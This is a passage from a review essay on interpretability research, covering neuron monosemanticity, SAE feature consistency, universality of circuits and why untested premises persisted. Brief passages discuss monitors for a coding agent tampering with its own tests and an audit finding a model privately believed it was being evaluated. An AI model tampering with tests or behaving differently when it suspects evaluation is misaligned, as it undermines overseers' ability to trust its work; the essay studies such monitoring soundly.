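Whether 2.9% is small is also debatable. On the compute measure used above for SAEs, with the same assumed exponent of −0.05, it is equivalent to training the model with about 56% of the compute. An average can hide damage to particular abilities. One section of the paper describes restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, so the ablation apparently impaired the model's reasoning. In other models, *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) zeroed only the negative inputs to the nonlinear function in a small set of neurons, which disrupted the models' grammar. Control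 ablations with a similar effect on overall prediction didn't do the same.

Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations into "modes", according to which earlier parts of the network caused them and how later parts used them. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Defining a neuron's job this way is better than asking whether its inputs look alike to a person, but it differs from the definition behind the original premise. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. A safety team may care most about the rare modes.

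The paper also used AI agents to write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways.

Given a description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this test easy. If a neuron activates only on mentions of the Titanic, the description "ships" would still score well, because few random passages mention ships. A monitor would also process far more passages that don't activate the neuron than passages that do. If 100 out of 100,000 passages activate the neuron and the model is 95% accurate on both kinds, it will flag 95 passages correctly and 4,995 by mistake.

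The simulation test is harder to pass. A language model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers replaced the real activations in the network with these predictions. This recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. If ablation raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that can be restored, the simulation recovers about 0.006. Unlike a detection score, this result connects the descriptions to the neuron's effect on the network's output. But it applies only where the neuron is strongly active, and the descriptions may be much worse elsewhere.

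Agents could also use a neuron's description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The description must therefore include something that drives the neuron, but it needn't include everything that does. "Cat faces" would be enough to draw a picture that strongly excites the cat-and-car neuron, and "cat faces or car fronts" could do well on all three tests. These tests therefore can't show that a neuron has only one job, though predictable neurons are useful whether or not they do.

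### Evidence from outside Goodfire

Some of the support for neurons comes from people with no stake in the company. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from neurons need about as few components as circuits built from SAE features. This weakens the practical case for SAEs, although a circuit can be small even if some of its parts have no clear meaning.

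A neuron in a language model multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore studied what each neuron adds as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

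One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems polysemantic if judged by its inputs, which mix hacking with the Bible, but not if judged by its output, which is "John" in both cases. An automatic description of its inputs didn't mention "John". Two careful people could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a neuron is polysemantic.

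Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent related concepts. A fact spread over many neurons may therefore still be readable. In a companion study of safety applications, neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

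### Clean neurons and a tangled network

*Media Monitor* lists three critics whom MIT Technology Review quoted. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture.

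Their objections don't depend on neurons mixing unrelated concepts. Someone could know what every neuron does and still not know how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question, and that some readers took the essay too far.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how large that remaining problem is. The study covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and asked how many neurons each model must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Within each family of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed rose:

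| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

If 90% of the neurons in the largest Gemma model each represented only one concept, about 29,000 of the neurons needed for a single token would still represent more than one. The study's title overstates its data, since a count of neurons doesn't measure how mixed they are. The study does show that a falling share can make a network seem easier to understand while the amount to explain increases.

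The study also found that Tigges and colleagues had left one group of neurons untouched, the "shared expert" that processes every token. Counting that group, they had kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used, and warns that the router in that model may behave differently.

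Linsefors (2026) raises a further objection about where superposition occurs. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* agrees that neurons probably don't use it but expects something like it in the residual stream. (MLP is another name for a feed-forward layer.) Compression is much more necessary there. In GPT-2 Small, 36,864 feed-forward neurons all write to a stream of only 768 numbers. Linsefors also argues that having superposition in the neurons as well as in the residual stream would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. The last argument is that VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into parts, finds fewer active parts in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons. VPD is also from Goodfire, so this isn't independent support.

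If Linsefors is right, readable neurons won't give us a readable wiring diagram. Suppose a "cat" neuron adds (1, 0) to the stream and a "car" neuron adds (0.6, 0.8). A later neuron detects cats by taking the first number and subtracting 0.6. It gets 0.4 for a cat and 0 for a car, so it ignores cars. But its connection from the "car" neuron is still 60% as strong as its connection from the "cat" neuron. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study connections of this kind, which can be large even between parts that never interact on real data. Their paper came out two months before Cammarata's essay and still treats polysemantic neurons as an established fact.

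### Applying the same checks to the new claim

The claim that neurons have one main job should be checked as carefully as the claim it would replace. The people who reported the score also chose the threshold for "one thing", and they work for a company that benefits from a high score. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. These interests are a reason to want outside replication, but they don't justify dismissing the results. Cammarata was also correcting his own published work, which few researchers do.

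A null model would also help, because people can see patterns even in random directions, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline, but the 90% figure needs its own comparison, using the same descriptions, judges and rule for what counts as one job.

The choice of text also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that people wanted interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations. A neuron that serves one function on ordinary text may serve another on the unusual prompts that matter most for safety.

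### What would settle the dispute

The broadest version of the premise, that neurons in general are unreadable, has been refuted, and *Zoom In* never claimed it. Researchers still disagree about how many neurons in large language models mix unrelated concepts, and about whether superposition is the cause when they do.

The first needs a test with fake neurons. Researchers could combine the strongest examples from two randomly chosen neurons and present the result as one neuron. Judges who don't know which neurons are fake would then apply a written rule for "one job", fixed in advance, to real and fake neurons at all activation strengths. If they accept 90% of the real neurons and almost none of the fakes, Cammarata's estimate is about right. If they also accept 60% of the fakes, and always accept a neuron that truly has one job, the share of real neurons with one job is 75%, because 0.75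 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9. If they accept 90% of the fakes, the figure is not evidence about the network. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim but hasn't said whether it will include such a control.

To answer the second question, researchers need to find a circuit that does what the car-to-dog circuit was supposed to do, which is to spread a feature over neurons that normally serve unrelated purposes and recover it in a later neuron. Blocking that combination of signals should remove the later neuron's response to the feature without changing its other responses. One such circuit in an ordinary language model would prove that superposition happens among neurons. To show that superposition is the usual reason for mixed neurons, researchers would have to take a random sample of mixed neurons and find such circuits behind most of them. If a thorough search of that sample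 found none, and the neurons' training histories showed each new function developing from an old one, Cammarata's explanation would be much better.

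## Checking that features recur across models and training runs

Someone who has worked out what a neuron or learned feature does would like the explanation to hold for the next model too. Developers replace their models often, so an explanation that fits only one network may be out of date by the time anyone finishes it.

### The universality claim

In 2015, Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained several copies of an image classifier from different random starting weights and paired up neurons across the copies. Some features appeared reliably in several networks and others didn't. They also found groups of neurons that spanned the same low-dimensional subspace in each network, although the individual neurons differed.

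In 2020, *Zoom In* made this idea one of its three "speculative claims": "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." It reported that detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, had formed in four different image networks, and that some had also formed in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. (Cammarata's later reinterpretation concerns different examples.) *Zoom In* called this evidence anecdotal and pointed out that different features can have similar activations. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would be highly correlated.

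If the claim that features recur across models held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it to identify the features in each new model. If the claim were mostly false, they would have to choose a few important models to study and redo the work whenever those models changed.

Universality could mean that networks learn the same circuits, learn the same features, or only arrange inputs in a similar overall pattern. The evidence is different for each version.

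### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition wraps around, like the hours on a clock. With 12 numbers, 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, had learned this task for a larger set of numbers. It used what researchers now call the clock algorithm:

1. Place each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, as the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). On an ordinary clock *w* is 30°.
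2. Multiply the coordinates of the two points to get the point at the angle *w*(*a* + *b*). For example, cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is the right answer.

Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found another algorithm in networks trained on the same task. The pizza algorithm also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle. The direction of the average is halfway between the two numbers, or directly opposite that. Doubling its angle gives *w*(*a* + *b*) in either case. The score for *c* becomes

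|cos *w*(*a* − *b*)/2| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The extra factor is the distance of the average from the centre. Three sums with the answer 2 show what it does:

| Sum | Clock score for 2 | Direction of the average | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 o'clock | 1 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 7 o'clock | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | none (it is at the centre) | 0 |

A pizza network would fail on 10 + 4 if it had only one circle, so it uses several circles with different values of *w*.

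A network's architecture partly determines which algorithm it learns. The clock algorithm requires multiplication, while the pizza algorithm requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. A transformer whose attention weights depend on the input can use them to multiply. If the designer fixes the attention weights, the network can only average the two numbers before its feed-forward layer, and it learns the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues also found that small changes to the training settings or the random starting weights could change the algorithm, and that some networks ran several algorithms in parallel.

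This refutes the claim that networks trained on the same data always learn the same circuit. The difference matters in practice because someone who assumed that a pizza network used the clock algorithm would not expect its confidence to depend on how far apart the two numbers are.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the pizza and clock algorithms are the same at a more abstract level. In a pizza network that adds numbers modulo 59, some neurons repeat their activations about every 3.93 numbers (59/15). A neuron that is strongly active at one number is also strongly active 4 places away, so it roughly sorts numbers by their remainder after division by 4. Other groups of neurons give other rough remainders, and together these identify the answer, as in the Chinese remainder theorem. (If a number from 0 to 14 leaves remainder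 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8.) Neurons in a clock network follow the same pattern.

So whether the circuit is universal depends on how detailed the description is. Even two networks that both use the pizza algorithm could differ in how their feed-forward layers double the angle. Zhong and colleagues tried every input to check that the layer does this, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) set out to explain how. An auditor needs the level of description that predicts the behaviour in question, and the abstract one leaves out the pizza algorithm's weaknesses.

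### The dispute over group multiplication

Modular addition is one example of group multiplication, and another is combining two rearrangements of a list into one. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues studied small networks trained on several such tasks and concluded that the networks turn each element into a matrix, multiply the matrices, and compare the product with each possible answer. The clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. The general algorithm recurred across networks, but most groups have several suitable sets of matrices, and networks with different random seeds learned different ones.

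Later that year, Stander and colleagues described a different algorithm in networks trained to combine rearrangements. In their account, neurons sort the rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that put item 1 in the third position, and the network combines this information to find the answer.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart by looking at activations. For example, a neuron might be active whenever a rearrangement of three items puts item 1 first. That neuron picks out a coset, but its activation is also the entry in the first row and column of the rearrangement's matrix, which is 1 if item 1 comes first and 0 otherwise. Because the neuron fits both accounts, a researcher has to examine what later parts of the network do with it. In 2024, another team proposed a more complete description that draws on both accounts.

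To claim that a circuit recurs, researchers need a correct description of it in each network. If two teams can disagree about the algorithm in networks this small, a report that two large models share a circuit could easily mean only that the same method gave the same partial description of both.

### Neurons that recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models with different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens of text through all five and calculated the correlation between the activations of every pair of neurons across models. Only 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning that neurons in other models were consistently active on the same inputs. The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations and belonged to a few families. Some switched off attention heads, and others made the model more or less certain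 about the next token.

The models may have had more than 1–5% of their features in common. If one model represents "cat" with a single neuron and another spreads it over ten, no pair of neurons will match, even though both models represent cats. The test can also overcount shared features, as with the fur and dog detectors.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five such models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more common, especially in the deeper layers. More than 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly increased the models' loss, so the models use at least some of the neurons that recur.

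### How matching works

SAE features have no fixed order, so feature 17 in one SAE has no reason to correspond to feature 17 in another. Researchers match features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarities in this table are invented:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (French text) | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
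| A2 (dates) | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| A3 (years) | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| A4 (legal citations) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The simplest method matches each feature in SAE A with the most similar feature in SAE B. Both A2 and A3 then match B2. One-to-one pairing doesn't allow this and looks for the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2, A3 with B3 and A4 with B4, for a total of 2.67. Researchers then count a pair as the same feature if its similarity reaches a threshold:

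| Threshold | Shared, by most similar feature | Shared, by one-to-one pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 25% |

The same two SAEs share anywhere from 25% to 75% of their features, depending on the similarity threshold for counting a pair as a match. The average similarity of the pairs, which doesn't require a threshold, is 0.67. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three such measures side by side, which makes its results easier to compare with others.

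A threshold of 0.7 is common. Two directions with this similarity are about 45° apart, so they are far from identical but very unlikely to match by luck. In a space of 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given feature would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15. Being paired is much weaker evidence than passing the threshold, because one-to-one pairing gives every feature a partner, even when the best one available is a poor match, as with A4 and B4.

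### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. Only the SAEs' random starting weights differed. The researchers paired the two SAEs' features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

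By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for a larger SAE, with 131,000 features, on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Their results changed little whether they paired features one-to-one or matched each feature to the most similar one in the other SAE. The threshold probably also mattered less than in the invented table, because most pairs were either very similar or almost unrelated.

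Some features that appeared in only one SAE were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and was active on characters inside longer words. An easily described feature may therefore be missing from another SAE trained on the same model.

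Each comparison used only one model, so these results are about SAEs and don't show that models differ. If two SAEs trained on the same model share only 30% of their features, a similarly low figure for two different models could be entirely due to the SAEs.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, replied that better training can make SAEs much more consistent. They reported a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. This is an average similarity over one-to-one pairs of features, so it isn't comparable with the 42%. They also used half as many features and a different part of the model, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. But about 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, which suggests substantial agreement.

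The average hides a large difference between common and rare features:

| Times active per million tokens | Number of features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Low consistency doesn't necessarily mean the features are wrong. On artificial data with 80 real features, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with room for 160. The learned features matched the real ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but two SAEs matched each other at only 0.77. Because the SAEs had room for more features than existed, each run could learn different near-copies of the same real features.

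In the most detailed study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often.

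Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same part of the activation space. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points on a circle. One SAE might cover the plane of the circle with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both SAEs cover the same plane, but their most similar directions are 60° apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature in one matches any in the other at a threshold of 0.7.

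They tested this on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in one plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every SAE, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features from one SAE also covered roughly the same subspace as those from another, much as Li, Yosinski and colleagues had found for neurons in 2015. But this subspace is large, with an effective size of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, so knowing it barely narrows down the possible features.

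Comparing features across seeds can also identify SAEs trained on random networks, which interpretability scores often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few of the features were stable across seeds.

More training data makes features more consistent, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Google's Gemma 2, the share of closely matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already nearly as good with 5 million, so it was almost no help in detecting that the features had not settled. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% even with 10 billion tokens.

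Researchers still disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues got their best scores from TopK and a close relative, while Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with the older sparsity penalty shared more features. Gerasimov and colleagues also favor the older type on consistency, reporting that 76–81% of its features were stable, although those SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Song and colleagues averaged over all features, which lowers the score of an SAE with many features that are hardly ever active.

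Some of the disagreement between seeds may have specific, fixable causes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces part of it to a few extremely large activations, which different SAEs reconstruct using different features. Those features can then dominate importance rankings. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) changed the architecture and training of TopK SAEs and reported better stability and lower reconstruction error.

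### Whether models converge on the same geometry

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that more capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. To test this, they ran 1,024 images through vision models and the images' captions through language models, then checked whether each pair of models arranged the items in the same way. Better language models generally agreed more with vision models.

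*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One cause is width, because many measures give a score above zero even for unrelated activations, and the excess grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. Another is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. That is the best of 144 scores for two 12-layer models and the best of 1,600 for two 40-layer models.

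Their null model shuffles the captions, so that each image is paired with the wrong text, and then repeats the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. If *T* is the real score and *c* is the score that only 5% of the shuffled analyses exceed, then

calibrated score = (*T* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), or 0 if *T* is below *c*

For example, a score of 0.45 with a cutoff of 0.40 becomes 0.08, while a score of 0.30 with a cutoff of 0.10 becomes 0.22, so the lower raw score is stronger evidence of similarity.

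Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the similarity score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, a common measure that compares the overall pattern of similarities. It stayed near 0.85 for a local measure, which finds the ten items closest to each item in each model and counts how many are the same. Unrelated models would agree on only about 1% of these neighbours, whatever their width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

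*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement isn't only local. For each model, the paper draws the shortest network of links that connects all the items, then counts the links that two models share. After the same calibration, agreement was significant for all 204 pairs and generally rose with capability. It weakened sharply when the lengths of the links also had to match.

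Their measure is less global than it sounds, because the shortest connecting network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of all the links. The correlation of 0.968 between their scores and the neighbourhood scores is therefore not surprising. But both teams agree that relationships between items converge much more clearly than distances do.

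Even perfect agreement about neighbours wouldn't be enough to move a probe from one model to another, because a probe depends on the direction of a feature. Rotating every activation in a model changes the direction of every feature but leaves all the distances and neighbours unchanged.

### Which version survives

The evidence supports only a narrower version of the universality premise. Researchers have refuted the strong version for circuits by showing that networks can solve the same task with different algorithms, though these may belong to one family. A weaker version has good support for features. Common features with a large effect on the output tend to recur across models with the same design and data, and across SAEs trained on the same model. Rare features often don't recur, at least not in a form that current SAEs find consistently. The claim that neighbourhoods converge has held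 up against a proper null model, but this version helps least with reusing an explanation.

Most of these studies compared small language models or different SAEs trained on one model. They provide little evidence about whether a feature remains after the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, which is the change developers make most often.

### Carrying a finding to the next model

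A developer has found an SAE feature that is active when a coding agent is about to tamper with its own tests. The company now has a new version of the agent. How much of the earlier work it can reuse depends on what changed:

| Change | What the developer can reuse | What it must do again |
|---|---|---|
| More training from the same weights | The direction, as a first guess | Check for false alarms and misses, and repeat the interventions |
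| New random seed, same design and data | The labelled examples and the hypothesis | Find the direction again |
| New design or data | The examples, if they still suit the agent | Find the direction and work out the mechanism again |

Before looking at the new agent, the developer should train several SAEs with different seeds on the old one. If the feature appears in only one of them, failing to find it in the new agent would be weak evidence that the new agent lacks it. The developer should also check that the seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed, which probably explains some of another team's success in matching features between layers.

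The developer should also choose the matching method and threshold in advance. If the new agent was trained further from the old agent's weights, the developer can compare the features' directions. If the new agent was trained separately, the directions aren't comparable, so the developer should run the same text through both agents and compare when the features are active, as Gurnee and colleagues did with neurons. The text needs plenty of examples of tampering, because a feature for ordinary test-writing could match well on everything else. As a control, the developer should run the same search on a copy of the new agent with random weights.

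A feature whose activations match still has to pass the causal tests. Barez and colleagues recommend checking that a feature is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour and specific to it. The developer should run these tests on the new agent in a sandbox. If the original finding was a circuit, the tests should also include cases where a different mechanism would give a different result, such as 10 + 4 for the clock and pizza algorithms.

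The developer should then repeat the checks for later checkpoints. If a feature had an independent 80% chance of surviving each update, it would have about a 33% chance of surviving five. When a feature no longer matches, the developer should withdraw the monitor and search again using the old labelled examples.

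## Why untested assumptions lasted and what exposed them

Ten of the premises covered so far have dates clear enough to compare.

| Premise | In use from | First major challenge | Years | Kind of test | Verdict and what survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps reflect the trained model | 2014 | 2018, Adebayo and colleagues | 4 | Random weights | Refuted as a general claim; some methods pass |
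| Attention shows which words the model relied on | about 2015 | 2019, Jain and Wallace | 4 | Different attention weights | Refuted in general; more defensible for simple encoders |
| A neuron's top examples show what it detects | about 2015 | 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues | 6 | More datasets | Narrowed to the dataset used |
| A model uses what a probe can read | 2016 | 2020, Ravichander and colleagues | 4 | A property of no use to the model | Refuted; probes still show what is available |
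| The same features and circuits recur across networks | 2020 | 2023, *The Clock and the Pizza* | 3 | Full analysis of small networks | Narrowed, mainly to common features |
| Neurons mix unrelated concepts | 2020 | 2026, Cammarata | 6 | Rereading a circuit, retraining a network | Contested; some neurons are mixed |
| A successful edit confirms where a fact is stored | 2022 | 2023, Hase and colleagues | 1 | Comparing edits with tracing | Refuted; tracing still shows where information passes |
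| Consistency singles out what a model knows | 2022 | 2023, Farquhar and colleagues | 1 | Irrelevant words in the prompt | Refuted; the method works on some ordinary datasets |
| A trained direction with the right effect is one the model uses | 2023 | 2023, Makelov and colleagues | under 1 | Removing the disconnected part | Refuted as a rule; how often it fails is contested |
| An SAE finds the model's own units | 2023 | 2025, Leask and colleagues | 2 | SAEs of different sizes | Refuted for standard SAEs; they still help with discovery |

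The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement, especially for attention maps and top examples, which became common gradually. The table includes only premises with known problems, so it can't show how often an untested premise turns out to be false.

Premises from 2020 or earlier lasted three to six years, while those from 2022 and 2023 lasted two years at most. A premise adopted in 2023 can't have lasted more than three years by 2026, and the table omits false premises that nobody has caught yet, so the shorter times don't show that researchers have become quicker at checking their methods.

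### Cheap tests and new premises

Researchers could have run eight of the ten tests with little more than they had when the method appeared. Anyone who could draw a guided backpropagation map in 2014 could have randomized the network's weights and drawn the map again. Bolukbasi and colleagues needed only additional collections of sentences, and Farquhar and colleagues needed only a word such as "Banana". Comparing SAEs takes more work because someone has to train each one, but the teams that trained the first SAEs could have done that too.

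The two premises from 2020 are the exceptions. Nobody could show that two networks used different algorithms until someone had worked out an algorithm in full, and Cammarata's retraining relied on later improvements in network design. Even so, researchers could have looked in 2020 for a neuron that responded to the supposed combination of car and dog signals.

In nine of the ten rows, the challenge came from a different team than the one that introduced the method or claim, although some challengers had used the method themselves. The exception is Cammarata, who says the evidence he now rejects had convinced him too. Inventors sometimes ran the right control, as Bricken and colleagues did when they shuffled their small model's weights in 2023.

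Shone and Dunlap found in 2026 that the vectors neurons add to the residual stream steer open models about as well as trained methods do. Using these vectors requires no extra training, so researchers who had set neurons aside may have missed a simple way to steer models for years.

When researchers replaced a failed method, they usually adopted a new assumption too. To test whether a model uses a property, they went from probing for it to removing it from the model's representations. They also went from studying neurons to studying SAE features. Both new methods relied on assumptions that later failed.

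*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer method with a similar gap. One copy of a language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second copy rebuilds the vector from the description alone. Both copies are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. A reader who trusts the description assumes that text good enough to rebuild the vector must also be true.

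Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the first copy always wrote "harbour" when the activations indicated that the model suspected a test, and the second copy learned to decode it. The reconstruction could be excellent, but a reader would think the model was processing something about harbours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that training doesn't explicitly reward faithful or readable explanations, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated when it hadn't said so. The premise is still unproven in general, but this time readers learned that from the original paper.

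### Explanations for the delay

False premises survived everyday use partly because researchers had no correct explanations to check against, so a misleading saliency map didn't produce a visible error. Yet nobody tested the premises, even though the random-weights test requires only an untrained network, not correct explanations.

Persuasive pictures and stories better explain why these assumptions lasted. People recommended guided backpropagation for its sharp images, and Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns even in random directions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes the same problem with SAE features. A feature that researchers thought meant "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Once a feature has a convincing name, researchers can easily find examples that fit and may stop looking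 for ones that don't.

The scale used to report a result can also hide how bad it is. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs then available usually made a language model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Bushnaq thought many outsiders missed this because nearly all SAE papers reported the damage on a linear scale, where a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed, but replied that converting a loss into compute is difficult and that SAEs might be useful anyway.

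The use of null models spread slowly from one method to the next. Researchers tried random weights on saliency maps in 2018 and random labels on probes in 2019, but they didn't discover that interpretability scores failed on random language models until 2025. One reason may be that researchers worked in separate communities. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes a community studying language models that was at first mostly unaware of mechanistic research. When the two groups met, many in that community accused the mechanistic researchers of "rediscovering" existing methods, while the mechanistic researchers argued that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight. People who reinvent a method may also have to rediscover its controls. But Bricken and colleagues knew to try shuffled weights, so isolation can't be the whole explanation.

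Vague terms made it harder to see which tests were missing. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrow technical sense requires a causal claim, while the broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also refer to a cultural movement or to the whole field of interpretability. Someone who reads that a probe result is "mechanistic" may therefore assume that a causal test was run when none was. Zachary Lipton had made a similar complaint about the word "interpretability" in 2016.

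There is less direct evidence that the rewards for positive findings caused the delay. None of the ten well-known papers that Lin and Liu read closely included a full test that could have refuted an assumption, so a paper could succeed without one. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that interpretability researchers, themselves included, are strongly biased towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques. A long-standing critic thanked them for publicly explaining their change of direction and added, "Most people pivot quietly." If that is right, other researchers have learned about failures that they never published, but nobody has counted these cases.

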